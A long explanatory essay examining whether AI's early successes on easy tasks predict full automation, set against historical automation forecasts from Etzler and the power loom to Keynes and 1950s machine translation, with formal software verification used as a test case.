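# Do early AI successes on easy tasks predict broad gains? The record of automation forecasts, and the test in software and formal verification

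## What exactly is being claimed, and what would count as being right?

An automation forecast is a prediction that a machine will take over work that people now do. Writers have made such forecasts since at least the 1830s, first about machinery, later about computers, and now about large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The forecasts often follow an early success, when a machine does the easier part of a job and observers conclude that it will soon do the rest. People have long disagreed about whether that conclusion is justified. LLMs have revived the disagreement, and there is a good deal of evidence on it from writing software and from proving mathematically that software is correct.

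Developers train an LLM on a vast body of text until it predicts well what comes next, and the resulting model can write prose, code or proofs. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times and the training process strengthens whatever earned a good score. An LLM can also work as an agent, using tools to carry out a task. For example, it can run the code it has written, get an error message and try again. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis on LLMs that write proofs, describes a rapid shift from models that produced plausible fragments of code to models that can navigate and repair a large program.

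### The two arguments

The optimist reasons as follows.

1. LLMs already do the easy tasks in a field.
2. Their scores on tests in that field keep rising, as each new model does tasks that the last one failed.
3. So LLMs will do the remaining tasks as well.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, applies this reasoning to proofs about software. LLMs were getting good at writing such proofs but still needed a specialist to guide them, and Kleppmann found it "not hard to extrapolate" to full automation within a few years. Others extrapolate much further. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a graph showing a steep rise in the length of tasks that models can complete. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes and disputes the conclusion many readers draw from it, that models may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

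The sceptic starts from history.

1. Every technology does the easy part of a job first.
2. Past forecasters mistook that easy part for most of the work.
3. So LLMs will stall on the hard remainder, the part of the job still undone after the easier tasks have gone to the machine.

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Hubert Dreyfus, two early critics of AI, sharpened the sceptic's case with the first-step argument, which holds that an early success is no evidence that the same approach will reach the final goal. In a newer version of the sceptic's case, Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, relays the judgement of a long-running Stanford study that scaling, or improving models by making them bigger and training them on more data, is hitting limits. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that rising scores on benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) mean less than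 they seem to, because benchmarks need answers that a machine can mark, which leads their makers to favour clear-cut tasks over messy, ordinary work.

Both arguments have a gap. Rising scores justify a forecast about the remaining tasks only if those tasks differ from the finished ones in degree. If they differ in kind, a model could keep improving at one kind indefinitely without getting better at the other. The sceptic relies on a history of bad forecasts, but that is evidence about forecasters. A forecaster can be wrong because a machine took fifteen years to arrive instead of five, or because a task filled an hour of the working day instead of all of it, without the machine having stalled.

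The sceptic must also show that earlier machines are the right reference class for LLMs, that is, the right past cases for judging the new forecast. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* questions this on the grounds that people moved on to brain work when machines took over muscle work, and it is far from obvious what they would move on to if machines took over brain work as well. This is a fair objection to anyone who says that people will always find other jobs, but it doesn't show that LLMs will be able to do the brain work, which is the point in dispute.

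### Four claims in one forecast

A forecast such as "AI will automate law" usually combines four claims: that a machine can do the task, that it will do so by a certain date, that this will remove most of the job, and that people will work less as a result.

In an invented example, a consultant tells a county archive in 2010 that by 2015 software will transcribe its handwritten registers, that this will take away most of an archivist's job, and that archivists will then work a three-day week. Working software arrives in 2024. Transcription had filled 12 of the archivist's 40 hours, and checking the software's output takes 2, so the software saves 10 hours, a quarter of the job. But the public can now search the registers online and sends more enquiries, and answering them takes up the 10 hours. The consultant was right that software could do the task, but the date was nine years out, most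 of the job is still there, and the archivist still works 40 hours. Admirers and critics could therefore disagree about whether the forecast succeeded without either getting a fact wrong.

The four claims also need different evidence. A test of the machine is evidence of what it can do, and a series of tests is evidence of when it will reach a given ability. How much of a job disappears depends on how workers' hours are divided among tasks, which no test of the machine measures. Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists who regard AI as a "normal technology" that will spread gradually, point out that AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. Whether people end up working less depends on demand, as in the archive. A chart from the Carnegie Endowment, a policy institute, reduces the debate about AI and jobs to when AI will complete many work tasks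 reliably and how strong the forces that create new jobs are, two questions that need separate answers.

### What makes a task hard

The word "hard" also needs defining, because LLMs may do well at tasks that are hard in one sense and badly at tasks that are hard in another.

Some tasks are hard because they are long, and METR uses length to measure difficulty. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR's staff estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve to each AI agent's results that gives its chance of success at any task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. Length is a rough guide to difficulty, since some long tasks, such as addressing ten thousand envelopes, are easy.

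Other tasks are hard because they are rare, so that the training text holds few examples, or because they need a new idea. A short proof may depend on an intermediate statement that no familiar method suggests. From outside, rarity and the need for ideas can be difficult to tell apart. *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*, a newsletter piece from March 2026, describes a failed attempt to get the LLM Claude to write a good liveness property, which is a requirement that something must eventually happen. Its author could not tell whether the cause was thin training data or the complexity of such properties. (The author also allowed that the whole piece might be obsolete by June.)

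Then there are tasks whose results are hard to check. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a novel diet: anyone can propose one in a sentence, and it takes years to find out whether it does people any good. A sudoku is the reverse, slow to solve and trivial to check. The essay ties the ease of training AI on a task to five conditions:

- people agree on what a good answer is
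- checking an answer takes seconds
- a system can check many answers at once
- the result of the check tracks the quality of the answer closely
- the check can rank answers as well as pass or fail them

The essay concludes that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify, which is the boldest form of the optimist's premise. The claim does not cover tasks that fail either condition. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* makes a similar distinction. It reports that progress on several measures of AI capability sped up around 2024, but that this may not be true of tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

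Finally, a task can be hard to state precisely. *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*, an essay on why few programmers prove their programs correct, gives the example "this should distinguish parks from birds". A person can understand this requirement at once from some pictures of parks and birds, but it is hard to express mathematically because the pictures are only examples and do not define the difference.

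### Plateau or delay

A plateau is a lasting stop or sharp slowing of progress on the hard tasks that remain. In a delay, the forecast date passes but progress continues. The two look the same on the day of the missed deadline, so the evidence has to come from the trend. An evaluator can measure that trend by choosing a set of tasks that every current model fails and giving the same set to each new model. If each new model solves a larger share, even at half the expected pace, the forecast is late. If the share hardly changes over several generations of models, while developers spend more and more on each, progress has plateaued. The set must still contain some hard tasks, because results also level off on a saturated benchmark, where the best systems already score near the maximum and have little room to improve.

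Progress can be slower than forecast without being slower than before. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, projections based on METR's measure give task lengths 33 times what OpenAI sees in its own internal work and 41 times what Google sees. OpenAI's internal figure also grew far more slowly than those projections from June to October 2026. These gaps are good reasons to distrust the projections, but they don't yet show a plateau, because OpenAI's internal figure did grow.

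One forecast of slowing is precise enough to score. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), up from roughly threefold (doubling every seven and a half months) before 2024. It expected growth to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable part of spending on computing. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were improving rapidly in abilities relevant to AI research. That finding is consistent with either pace, so it does not settle the forecast, which has until the end of 2027 to come true. Even if growth slows to threefold a year, time horizons will still be lengthening quickly.

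The trend is difficult to see on hard-to-verify tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Yet METR rated newer models "borderline above the bar" on the same kind of task, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". That looks more like slow improvement than a plateau, but the evidence is a few people's ratings, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

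### Formal verification, by way of a sorting function

Formal verification avoids most of this trouble. It means proving mathematically that a program meets a stated requirement for every input the proof covers. Testing cannot do that for a program that takes a list of numbers, because there are infinitely many lists and a tester can try only some of them. Formal verification requires a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. It usually also requires a proof assistant, which is software such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle that checks the proofs people or LLMs write in it.

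Take a function that sorts lists of whole numbers. *Week 9*, a set of course notes, gives its specification in Lean in two halves. For every input list,

- the output is ordered: if position i comes before position j, the number at i is no greater than the number at j;
- the output is a rearrangement of the input: it contains the same numbers, each the same number of times.

The program is insertion sort, which takes the numbers one at a time and puts each into its place in a list already in order. To prove it correct, we first show that inserting a number x into an ordered list keeps the list ordered. If the list is empty, the result is x alone, which is ordered. Otherwise, the list has a first number, h. If x is no greater than h, the program puts x in front, and the result is ordered because h is no greater than anything after it. If x is greater than h, the program leaves h in front and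 inserts x into the rest of the list, which is shorter. If we assume that insertion works on shorter lists, the rest comes out in order, and h belongs in front because it is no greater than x or any other number there. By induction, insertion works on ordered lists of every length. It also never drops or copies a number. The program sorts any list by repeated insertion, starting from an empty one, so its output is always ordered and a rearrangement of the input, as the specification requires.

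A human reader will be convinced well before the end of the proof. A proof assistant requires every step, down to the fact that if a ≤ b and b ≤ c then a ≤ c. If the proof omits the case where x is greater than h, the kernel, which is the part of the assistant that checks proofs, rejects the whole proof even if the rest is correct. The kernel is also a program and can have bugs. After AI agents found some in Lean's kernel, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced four additional kernels that users can run to recheck their proofs.

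A kernel cannot check whether the specification is the right one. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass, because an empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order. *Another classic mis-specification*, a University of Washington lecture slide, gives the example of a program that overwrites an array of n numbers with 1, 2, 3 and so on up to n.

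| Program | Output for the input 5, 3, 5 | Ordered? | Rearrangement of the input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion sort | 3, 5, 5 | yes | yes |
| Return an empty list | (empty) | yes | no |
| Write 1 to n | 1, 2, 3 | yes | no |
| Return the input unchanged | 5, 3, 5 | no | yes |

A proof that the empty-list program meets the half specification would be perfectly valid, and the program would be useless.

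Formal verification is useful for testing the two arguments because there is no dispute about whether an LLM has succeeded. As Kleppmann points out, it does not matter if the model makes things up, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. The tasks also range from trivial to enormous. The sorting proof fits on a page. The seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, had 8,700 lines of C in 2009, and by Kleppmann's figures its proof took 200,000 lines of Isabelle and 20 person-years, or half a working day per line of C. If success on small functions does not predict success on systems of that size, results in this field should show the gap.

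AI's ability to write a program also doesn't guarantee that it can prove the program correct. In February, de Moura (2026) observed in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that AI agents at Anthropic had written a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for under $20,000, but that AI could not yet prove it correct. By October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) was reporting proofs of security properties for 123 software libraries, which is a substantial achievement but different from, and narrower than, fully verifying a compiler.

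In practice, the test is limited by a shortage of tasks. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) explains that benchmarks hold only hundreds of tasks because experts have to write each task's specification, a model of the program and the statements to prove. Its own system settles 597 of 600 tasks in one benchmark and all 189 in another, so those two benchmarks can measure little further improvement.

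The field also favors the optimist, because a proof meets nearly all the conditions that make a task easy to train on, including an almost perfect automatic checker. A stall here would therefore badly damage the optimist's case. Success would be weaker evidence about other fields. It would show that LLMs can manage tasks that are long or need new ideas when a machine can check the answer, but not whether they can do so without such a check, which ordinary software work often lacks.

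## What did earlier generations expect machines to do to work, and what happened?

The sceptic's case rests on a history of failed forecasts, and few failed as completely as John Adolphus Etzler's. Etzler was a German engineer who led a group of emigrants to America in 1831. In *The paradise within the reach of all men, without labour* (1833), he promised to show how to create a paradise within ten years. Machines powered by wind, tide and sunshine would do all human work, and people would live in palaces, cross the ocean on floating islands and travel a thousand miles in twenty-four hours.

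### Seventy-two billion men

Etzler is unusual among prophets of leisure in having shown his working. The calculation for the tides goes like this:

1. A labourer working steadily can raise 20 pounds two feet every second.
2. To empty a basin ten feet deep, he must raise the water five feet on average. At that height he can shift about 8 cubic feet a minute, or 3,000 in the six and a quarter hours between high and low water.
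3. A ten-foot tide moves 360 million cubic feet of water over each square mile of sea. Doing the same by hand would take 120,000 men, or 240,000 in two shifts.
4. The United States has about 3,000 miles of coast. If machinery could use the tide for 100 miles out to sea, that makes 300,000 square miles and the power of 72 billion men.

Etzler estimated that the world had 500 million able-bodied workers, so the American coast alone offered 144 times the strength of the human race.

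Etzler's multiplication is correct, but it doesn't measure usable power. In modern units, each of his labourers delivers about 54 watts, and half of the 72 billion are on shift at any moment, which comes to roughly 2 terawatts. Oceanographers estimate that all the world's tides dissipate about 3.7 terawatts, so Etzler attributed more than half of the planet's supply to one country's coast. To get work out of a tide, people have to hold the water back and release it through a machine, or float something very heavy and harness its rise and fall. Walling in a single block of sea 100 miles square would take up to 400 miles of wall. The power available in nature sets an upper limit on useful work, and how much of it is usable depends on what people can build, afford and maintain.

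Etzler argued that once readers knew the power existed, how to apply it was "of secondary importance". If ten horses can move a load, he reasoned, a hundred certainly can. He saw that wind and tide are irregular, and proposed pumping water up to a pond while the wind blew and letting it run down through a wheel later, which electricity companies now do on a large scale. But he treated work as if it consisted only of force. He mentioned only in passing that his automatic foundry still needed people to make the first moulds, supervise the metal and take the finished articles away, and that his communal kitchen needed one or two people to watch the cooking.

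Henry David Thoreau reviewed the book in *Paradise (To Be) Regained* in November 1843, when the ten years had passed without the promised paradise. He granted that the power was there; "only the application is hard". He also doubted Etzler's estimate that 100 square feet of sail equalled one horse. He suspected that a loaded wagon with a sail that size would not get as far in a year as a horse would pull it. The two main difficulties he saw were making the machinery work and, much harder, persuading people to apply themselves to the task. He feared that the second would stretch the ten years to ten thousand.

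Thoreau also expressed the idea of a hard remainder well. You can begin with the little sticks or the great ones, he wrote, but "sooner or later you must saw them both". He went too far when he added that machinery could not make any really important work easier, since chainsaws have made sawing wood easier.

Etzler's own machines did badly. Antoni (2013), in *A Counterfeit Utopia*, relates that his followers soon left him and that he finally demonstrated one invention, the Satellite, to a drunken crowd in 1845. John Roebling, who had led the same group of emigrants, concentrated on making a better wire rope and went on to design the Brooklyn Bridge. Some of Etzler's wilder promises came true long after the deadline. By 1902 an express train was covering the roughly 960 miles from New York to Chicago in 20 hours, faster than the thousand miles a day he had promised.

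### The automatic factory

Andrew Ure, a Scottish chemist, made a narrower forecast from machines that already existed. In *The Philosophy of Manufactures* (1835), he described the cotton mill as a vast automaton and argued that better machinery tends to eliminate human labour, or at least to replace trained men with cheaper, less skilled workers. He emphasized the self-acting mule. A spinning mule carries hundreds of spindles on a carriage, which rolls out to draw and twist the thread and rolls back to wind it up. On older mules, a skilled spinner pushed the carriage back and controlled the winding by hand. Richard Roberts, a Manchester engineer, built a mule that did both automatically, at the request of mill owners facing a strike. Ure expected it to end the spinners' bargaining power.

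Ure was right about the motion of the carriage but largely wrong about the job, because the machine did not eliminate the skilled spinner. Karl Marx noted in *Capital Volume One* (1867) that fine-spinning mills still needed a worker to help run the carriage in. The historian William Lazonick later found that skilled men in Lancashire kept minding the self-acting mules into the twentieth century, supervising assistants and backed by a strong union.

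In *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848), the philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill asked where industrial progress was leading. He doubted whether the mechanical inventions made so far had "lightened the day's toil of any human being". The longer passage quoted by Polimeni, Mayumi and colleagues shows that Mill thought machines should shorten labour, but that so far they had allowed a larger population to live the same life of drudgery and more manufacturers to make fortunes.

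Marx replied that employers buy machines to make goods more cheaply, not to lighten toil. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a spinner works a twelve-hour day and produces enough in the first six hours to cover the wage. If machinery makes the things the spinner lives on cheaper, four hours may be enough. The employer then keeps the product of eight hours instead of six, and the day is still twelve hours long. On this account, we cannot predict from a machine's performance whether its operator will work shorter hours.

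Mill's doubt was reasonable in 1848 but out of date within a few decades. Michael Huberman and Chris Minns compiled working hours for the industrialised countries from 1870 to 2000, and found that they fell from roughly 3,000 a year per worker to well under 2,000. Machines made shorter hours possible, but they were not the only cause. The Progressive Economy Forum points to the Factory Acts, which began to restrict hours in 1833, and to the trade unions. Even Marx, who expected little from Parliament, welcomed the legal limit on the working day.

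### The power loom

Weaving is the best-documented case of a machine taking over nearly all of a task. On a handloom, the weaver raises and lowers the lengthwise threads, sends a shuttle across between them, beats the new thread into place and winds up the finished cloth. The first power looms did all of these things, so an observer in 1820 might well have concluded that weaving would disappear as an occupation.

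Bessen (2008), in *More Machines or Better Machines?*, explains why it took so much longer. Somebody still had to replace the bobbin in the shuttle when the yarn ran out, mend broken threads and catch faults before they spoiled the cloth. At first, a skilled weaver could tend only two power looms, and beginners might keep theirs running just a fifth of the time. Making the loom faster raised output by less than the gain in speed, because a faster loom also empties its bobbin sooner. Suppose a bobbin lasts five minutes and takes one minute to replace. If the loom's speed doubles, the bobbin lasts two and a half minutes but still takes one minute to replace, so output rises by only 71 per cent.

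By 1902 a weaver was minding seven or eight looms, and bobbin changing had begun to be automated. Bessen (2012), in *More Machines, Better Machines…or Better Workers?*, attributes much of the century's gain to the weavers, who learned to spend less time watching each loom. The labour saving that looked complete when the power loom arrived therefore took most of a century to achieve.

Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, gives the often-repeated figure that power looms automated 98 per cent of the labour in a yard of cloth in the nineteenth century. His more technical papers imply a slightly smaller saving. In the 2008 paper, a weaver in 1902 produces over 25 times as much per hour as one in 1802, which is a saving of about 96 per cent. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, puts the rise in output per hour across cotton textiles at nearly thirtyfold, or a saving of just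 under 97 per cent. A saving of 98 per cent would need a fiftyfold rise. The difference matters because the number of jobs depends on the labour left in each yard, and a saving of 96 per cent leaves twice as much as a saving of 98 per cent.

The number of jobs also depends on demand. By Bessen's figures, American consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold over the same century. Making a hundred times as much cloth with a thirtieth of the labour per yard takes more than three times as much labour in total, or twice as much if the saving per yard is 98 per cent. The number of factory weaving jobs did increase.

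The reason lies in how buyers respond to a lower price. In Bessen's model, competition passes the saving in labour on to customers, so when output per hour doubles, the price halves. What happens to employment then turns on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one per cent:

*percentage change in jobs ≈ (elasticity − 1) × percentage change in output per hour*

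If the elasticity is 1.5, halving the price multiplies sales by 2.8, and with each yard taking half the labour, jobs grow by about 40 per cent. If the elasticity is 0.5, sales grow by 40 per cent and jobs shrink by about 30 per cent.

Bessen argues that the elasticity of demand falls as a product gets cheaper. When cloth is expensive, people buy a first set of clothes and little else, so a price cut brings in many new buyers and new uses, such as curtains. Once nearly everyone has the clothes and curtains they want, a further cut sells little more. American makers of broadwoven cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Imports explain part of that loss, especially since the mid-1990s, but most of the earlier decline in manufacturing jobs came from technology and changing demand. One rival explanation, that productivity grew faster in manufacturing than elsewhere,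 cannot account for the early growth of jobs in these industries. Another is that richer people spend a smaller share of their income on necessities, but this doesn't explain why cloth once behaved like a luxury.

The model explains the past well, but it is hard to use for forecasting because nobody knows in advance when buyers will stop wanting more. It also assumes that the machine leaves some work for people to do on each unit. If a loom needed no weaver, demand for cloth could rise a thousandfold without creating any weaving jobs. Bessen thinks such complete replacement has been rare, but whether it stays rare is especially important for forecasting the effects of AI.

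The new jobs also did not go to the people who had lost the old ones. In Britain, cheap machine-spun yarn at first raised demand for handloom weavers, and their wages rose (IMF 2025). Then machines took over weaving too. The Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026) gives employment figures in which handloom weavers outnumbered all cotton factory workers until 1833, then declined in number during the 1830s. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) describe fewer, lower-paid power-loom workers replacing several hundred thousand well-paid artisans. This is consistent with the growing workforce Bessen describes, because he counts factory weavers in America, while Acemoglu and Johnson count artisans in Britain.

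Japan's silk industry had a different outcome again. Kawaguchi, Okazaki and Zhu (2025), in *Factory Automation, Labor Demand, and Market Dynamics*, found that early twentieth-century factories that adopted power looms did not reduce their number of female weavers relative to nearby factories that kept the old looms. But low-wage, unproductive plants closed and the industry as a whole lost jobs, which a study of only the adopting factories would have missed.

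Cash machines are a more recent example of the same offset. Bessen reports that the machines cut the number of tellers in an average American urban branch from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004, but that banks opened 43 per cent more urban branches because each was cheaper to run. By these figures, the number of urban tellers fell by about 7 per cent, so the new branches offset most of the loss. Teller numbers have dropped considerably since, as customers have stopped visiting branches.

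### The fifteen-hour week

In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that in a century, living standards in the advanced countries would be four to eight times as high and people would work about fifteen hours a week, mostly to keep themselves occupied. *The 15-Hour Week* (Crafts 2021, later published in *Economica*) checks both predictions against British data.

| | 1931 | 2011 | Keynes, for 2030 |
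|---|---|---|---|
| Real income per person (1931 = 100) | 100 | 515 | 400 to 800 |
| Men's paid work, hours a year | 2,500 | 1,840 | 780 |

The income prediction had come true nineteen years early. Hours had fallen by 660 of the 1,720 needed (38 per cent), and the fall was slowing. It came to only about a tenth in the last thirty years. Keynes's error is partly understandable, because he was extrapolating from an unusually good period. In Huberman and Minns's data, a large part of the long decline comes before 1930, much of it just after the First World War, when many countries adopted the eight-hour day.

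People could have had the short week if they had been content with the old income. At 2011 productivity, a 1931 standard of living would take roughly seven hours of work a week, assuming the same share of people in work. Big Think gives a more cautious upper limit of fifteen hours. But people mostly used the gain to buy more goods. Economists disagree about why. Possible reasons are that higher pay makes an hour off more expensive, new products create new wants, advertising encourages those wants, and people try to keep up with their neighbours.

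Crafts adds another reason: people now work partly to pay for a long retirement. A 20-year-old man could expect less than five years of retirement in 1931 and more than sixteen in 2011. Over a whole lifetime, time free of paid work rose by 58 per cent, slightly more than the 53 per cent that Crafts thinks Keynes would have predicted had he thought in lifetimes. This is only a partial defence of Keynes, who forecast a working week. Crafts had to supply the assumptions about retirement and life expectancy himself. Three-quarters of the extra retirement comes from men living longer, and mechanisation explains only a limited part of that. Some of the time free of paid work also went on housework, so leisure proper rose by 42 per cent, against the 56 or 57 per cent that Crafts thinks Keynes would have expected.

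### Housework

Few people have ever had as many labour-saving machines as the twentieth-century housewife, but the historian of technology Ruth Schwartz Cowan found in *More Work for Mother* (1983) that the machines removed a great deal of drudgery and saved very little time. The gas stove ended the need to chop wood, which had been the husband's job. The washing machine replaced the laundress and the commercial laundry, which brought the washing back into the home. Families also began to expect more elaborate meals and clean clothes more often, and the car added driving to mothers' work.

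American averages for people aged 25 to 54, which Crafts cites for a different purpose, fit this account closely.

| Hours a week | 1930 | 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Women, housework | 45.9 | 39.1 |
| Men, housework | 5.8 | 12.0 |
| Women, paid work | 10.1 | 15.7 |
| Men, paid work | 44.7 | 40.1 |
| Total for one man and one woman | 106.5 | 106.9 |

Women's housework fell by nearly seven hours a week, but men's rose by about six. Refrigerators, vacuum cleaners and washing machines worked well, but after forty years of them, an average man and an average woman together did about as much housework as before, and slightly more work of all kinds.

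### The automation scare of the 1960s

By the 1960s, people were worrying about computers as they once had about looms. In March 1964, a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. Along with revolutions in weaponry and human rights, it described "cybernation", the union of computers with self-regulating machines. The signatories believed cybernation would bring almost unlimited productive capacity and need less and less human labour. Because they expected that jobs would no longer distribute income, they wanted the government to guarantee everyone an income as a right. A year later, the computer scientist Herbert Simon forecast machines able to do any human work.

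Congress set up a national commission on automation in the same year, which reported in 1966. The commission agreed that technical change was quick. Output per hour had grown by around 3 per cent a year since the war, up from about 2 per cent before it. But the commission blamed the unemployment of the preceding years mainly on weak demand. If output per hour grows by 3 per cent a year and the labour force by 1.5 per cent, demand must grow by about 4.5 per cent a year to keep unemployment from rising, and for several years it had grown more slowly than that. This is Bessen's argument about cloth applied to a whole economy. The commission concluded that technology "eliminates jobs, not work", but it took the lost jobs seriously enough to recommend public employment and a minimum income.

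Later events supported the commission's view. American unemployment fell from about 5 per cent in 1964 to 3.5 per cent in 1969, helped by tax cuts and then by spending on the Vietnam War. By 2000 the number of Americans in work had risen from about 69 million to 137 million. The memorandum predicted unemployment from what machines could do, without considering what people would buy.

### The forecasts scored

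| Forecast | Can machines do it? | When? | How much of the job goes? | Do people work less? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Etzler, 1833: no labour within ten years | Partly; the power sources work, but they do not replace all labour | Badly wrong | Nearly all in some trades, far from all overall | Yes, by over a third since 1870, but nowhere near zero |
| Ure, 1835: the self-running mill | Mostly right | No date | Overestimated; skilled minders stayed | No forecast |
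| Mill, 1848: doubt that machines had lightened toil | Not in dispute | No date | No forecast | Defensible then, wrong later |
| Keynes, 1930: high income and a 15-hour week | Right about output | Income early, hours late | No forecast for particular jobs | Right direction, 38 per cent of the way by 2011 |
| *The Triple Revolution*, 1964: ever less need for workers | Overestimated | No date, but supposedly under way | Right for some factory jobs | Wrong about mass unemployment |
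| US commission, 1966: jobs go, work remains | Right | Right for the rest of the 1960s | Right that losses would be real but partial | Right that work would remain |

Six well-known forecasts can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because people remember the spectacular ones. In these six, the optimists were mostly wrong about dates and about how people would use the time and money that machines saved. They were much less wrong about whether machines would keep improving. Output per hour in cotton, for example, did not plateau. It rose nearly thirtyfold in the nineteenth century and, by Bessen's figures, more than eight-hundredfold between 1810 and 2011.

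## How did the first forecasts of thinking machines fare?

Looms and mills had taken over manual work. In the 1950s computers began to do small pieces of mental work, and forecasters again inferred from success on the easy parts that machines would do the whole job. The two clearest cases are machine translation and the programs of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research. In both cases, forecasters specified what computers would do and by what date.

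### Sixty sentences of Russian

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences into a computer, which printed them in English. IBM and Georgetown University had built the system, which had six rules and a vocabulary of 250 items, counting stems and endings separately (Hutchins, 2004, *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*). The organisers chose a little over sixty sentences for it to translate, most of them about organic chemistry ("Starch is produced out of potatoes").

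The phrase "magnitude of angle" shows how the rules worked. The Russian stem *ugl-* can mean "coal" or "angle", and the dictionary listed both, with a code that made the machine check the ending. The code on the ending *-a* selected "angle"; the ending *-ya* would have produced "coal". Another code on the ending made the machine print "of" before the noun. The machine only had to match numbers, because Russian spelling already distinguishes the two words.

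Newspapers reported that Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, forecast that machines might well be translating in important fields in "five, perhaps three, years". He expected 100 rules to cover 20,000 words. That was eighty times the vocabulary with about seventeen times the rules, so he was assuming that most new words would behave like the old ones. Dostert and his colleague Paul Garvin also argued that a system that could translate Russian could handle anything, because Russian was a difficult language (Plumb, 1954, *New York Times*). Even if they were right, the machine had translated only sixty sentences, which did not show that it could translate Russian in general. IBM was a little more careful, warning in its announcement, quoted by CIO, that nobody could yet put in a Russian book at one end and get an English one out at the other.

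### The box in the pen

Research on machine translation grew quickly. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, estimated that it occupied the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers by the end of 1958 and cost about $3 million that year, compared with perhaps three workers and $10,000 in 1952. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had been one of those three, toured most of the American research groups and concluded that fully automatic, high-quality translation was an unreasonable aim. Researchers had solved many problems quickly and felt that a working system was close, but those problems were the simplest, and the "few" that remained were very hard.

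His example, in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), is about a boy who finds the toy box he has been looking for: "The box was in the pen." A reader knows that this is a playpen because toy boxes don't fit inside writing pens. Unlike with *ugl-*, the spelling doesn't help. The neighbouring words don't settle such cases either. The pen is for writing in "The pen was in the inkstand" but probably not in "The inkstand was in the pen", which uses the same words. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer work out the meaning of "pen" in the toy-box story.

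Bar-Hillel's colleagues suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge. He replied that it would need a universal encyclopedia, which he called "utterly chimerical". People know indefinitely many facts. Anyone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on, without storing each fact separately. A machine would have to infer such facts as needed, and nobody had a serious proposal for how.

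Bar-Hillel also explained why progress looked greater than it was. A Russian sentence of twenty words might have twelve or thirteen with more than one possible translation, which together allow tens of thousands of combinations. If a program settles all but four of these words, and each of the four has three translations, 81 combinations remain. The program has then eliminated over 99 per cent of the combinations by settling only the easy words, which are about two-thirds of the ambiguous ones.

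He recommended that machines work with human editors, and warned against smooth output that is right only 95 per cent of the time, because readers would not notice the errors. In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) found "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation", as quoted by the translation company Pangeanic, though it supported machine aids for human translators. Asia Times (2020) dates a drastic cut in funding from that year.

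ALPAC's chairman, John Pierce, also doubted that machine translation was needed, arguing that human translators were already meeting the demand (Pierce, 1965). That is a good reason to stop funding machine translation, but it has no bearing on whether it is possible. The funding cut also makes the later delay harder to interpret, since progress may have been slow partly because fewer people were working on the problem.

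### Thirty-eight theorems

Newell, Simon and the programmer J. C. Shaw had a better early result with the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs in elementary logic. Trying every possible sequence of steps would have taken far too long, so they gave the program heuristics, or rules of thumb, for picking steps likely to help. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) reports that it proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the foundations of mathematics.

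Chess programs had achieved less. In 1956 a program at Los Alamos beat a weak player on a six-by-six board. In 1957 another program played two passable amateur games on a full board.

Simon delivered the forecasts in a talk in November 1957, which he had written with Newell and which Conversable Economist, an economics blog, quotes at length. Computers had so far dealt with well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by a known procedure. Simon believed that heuristic programs would extend them to the ill-structured problems that fill a manager's day, such as drafting a policy on sick leave. He predicted that within ten years

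- a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it
- a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem
- a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value
- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them

Simon admitted that successful heuristic programs were "still very few". His examples were a program that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, one that played a fair game of checkers and one that designed small electric motors. In 1958 the three men wrote that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would be enough for a computer to prove the theorem and compose the music. Two years later, by Dreyfus's account, a ten-year-old novice beat their own chess program in 35 moves. In 1965 Simon made a broader forecast, that machines would be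 able to do any human work within twenty years.

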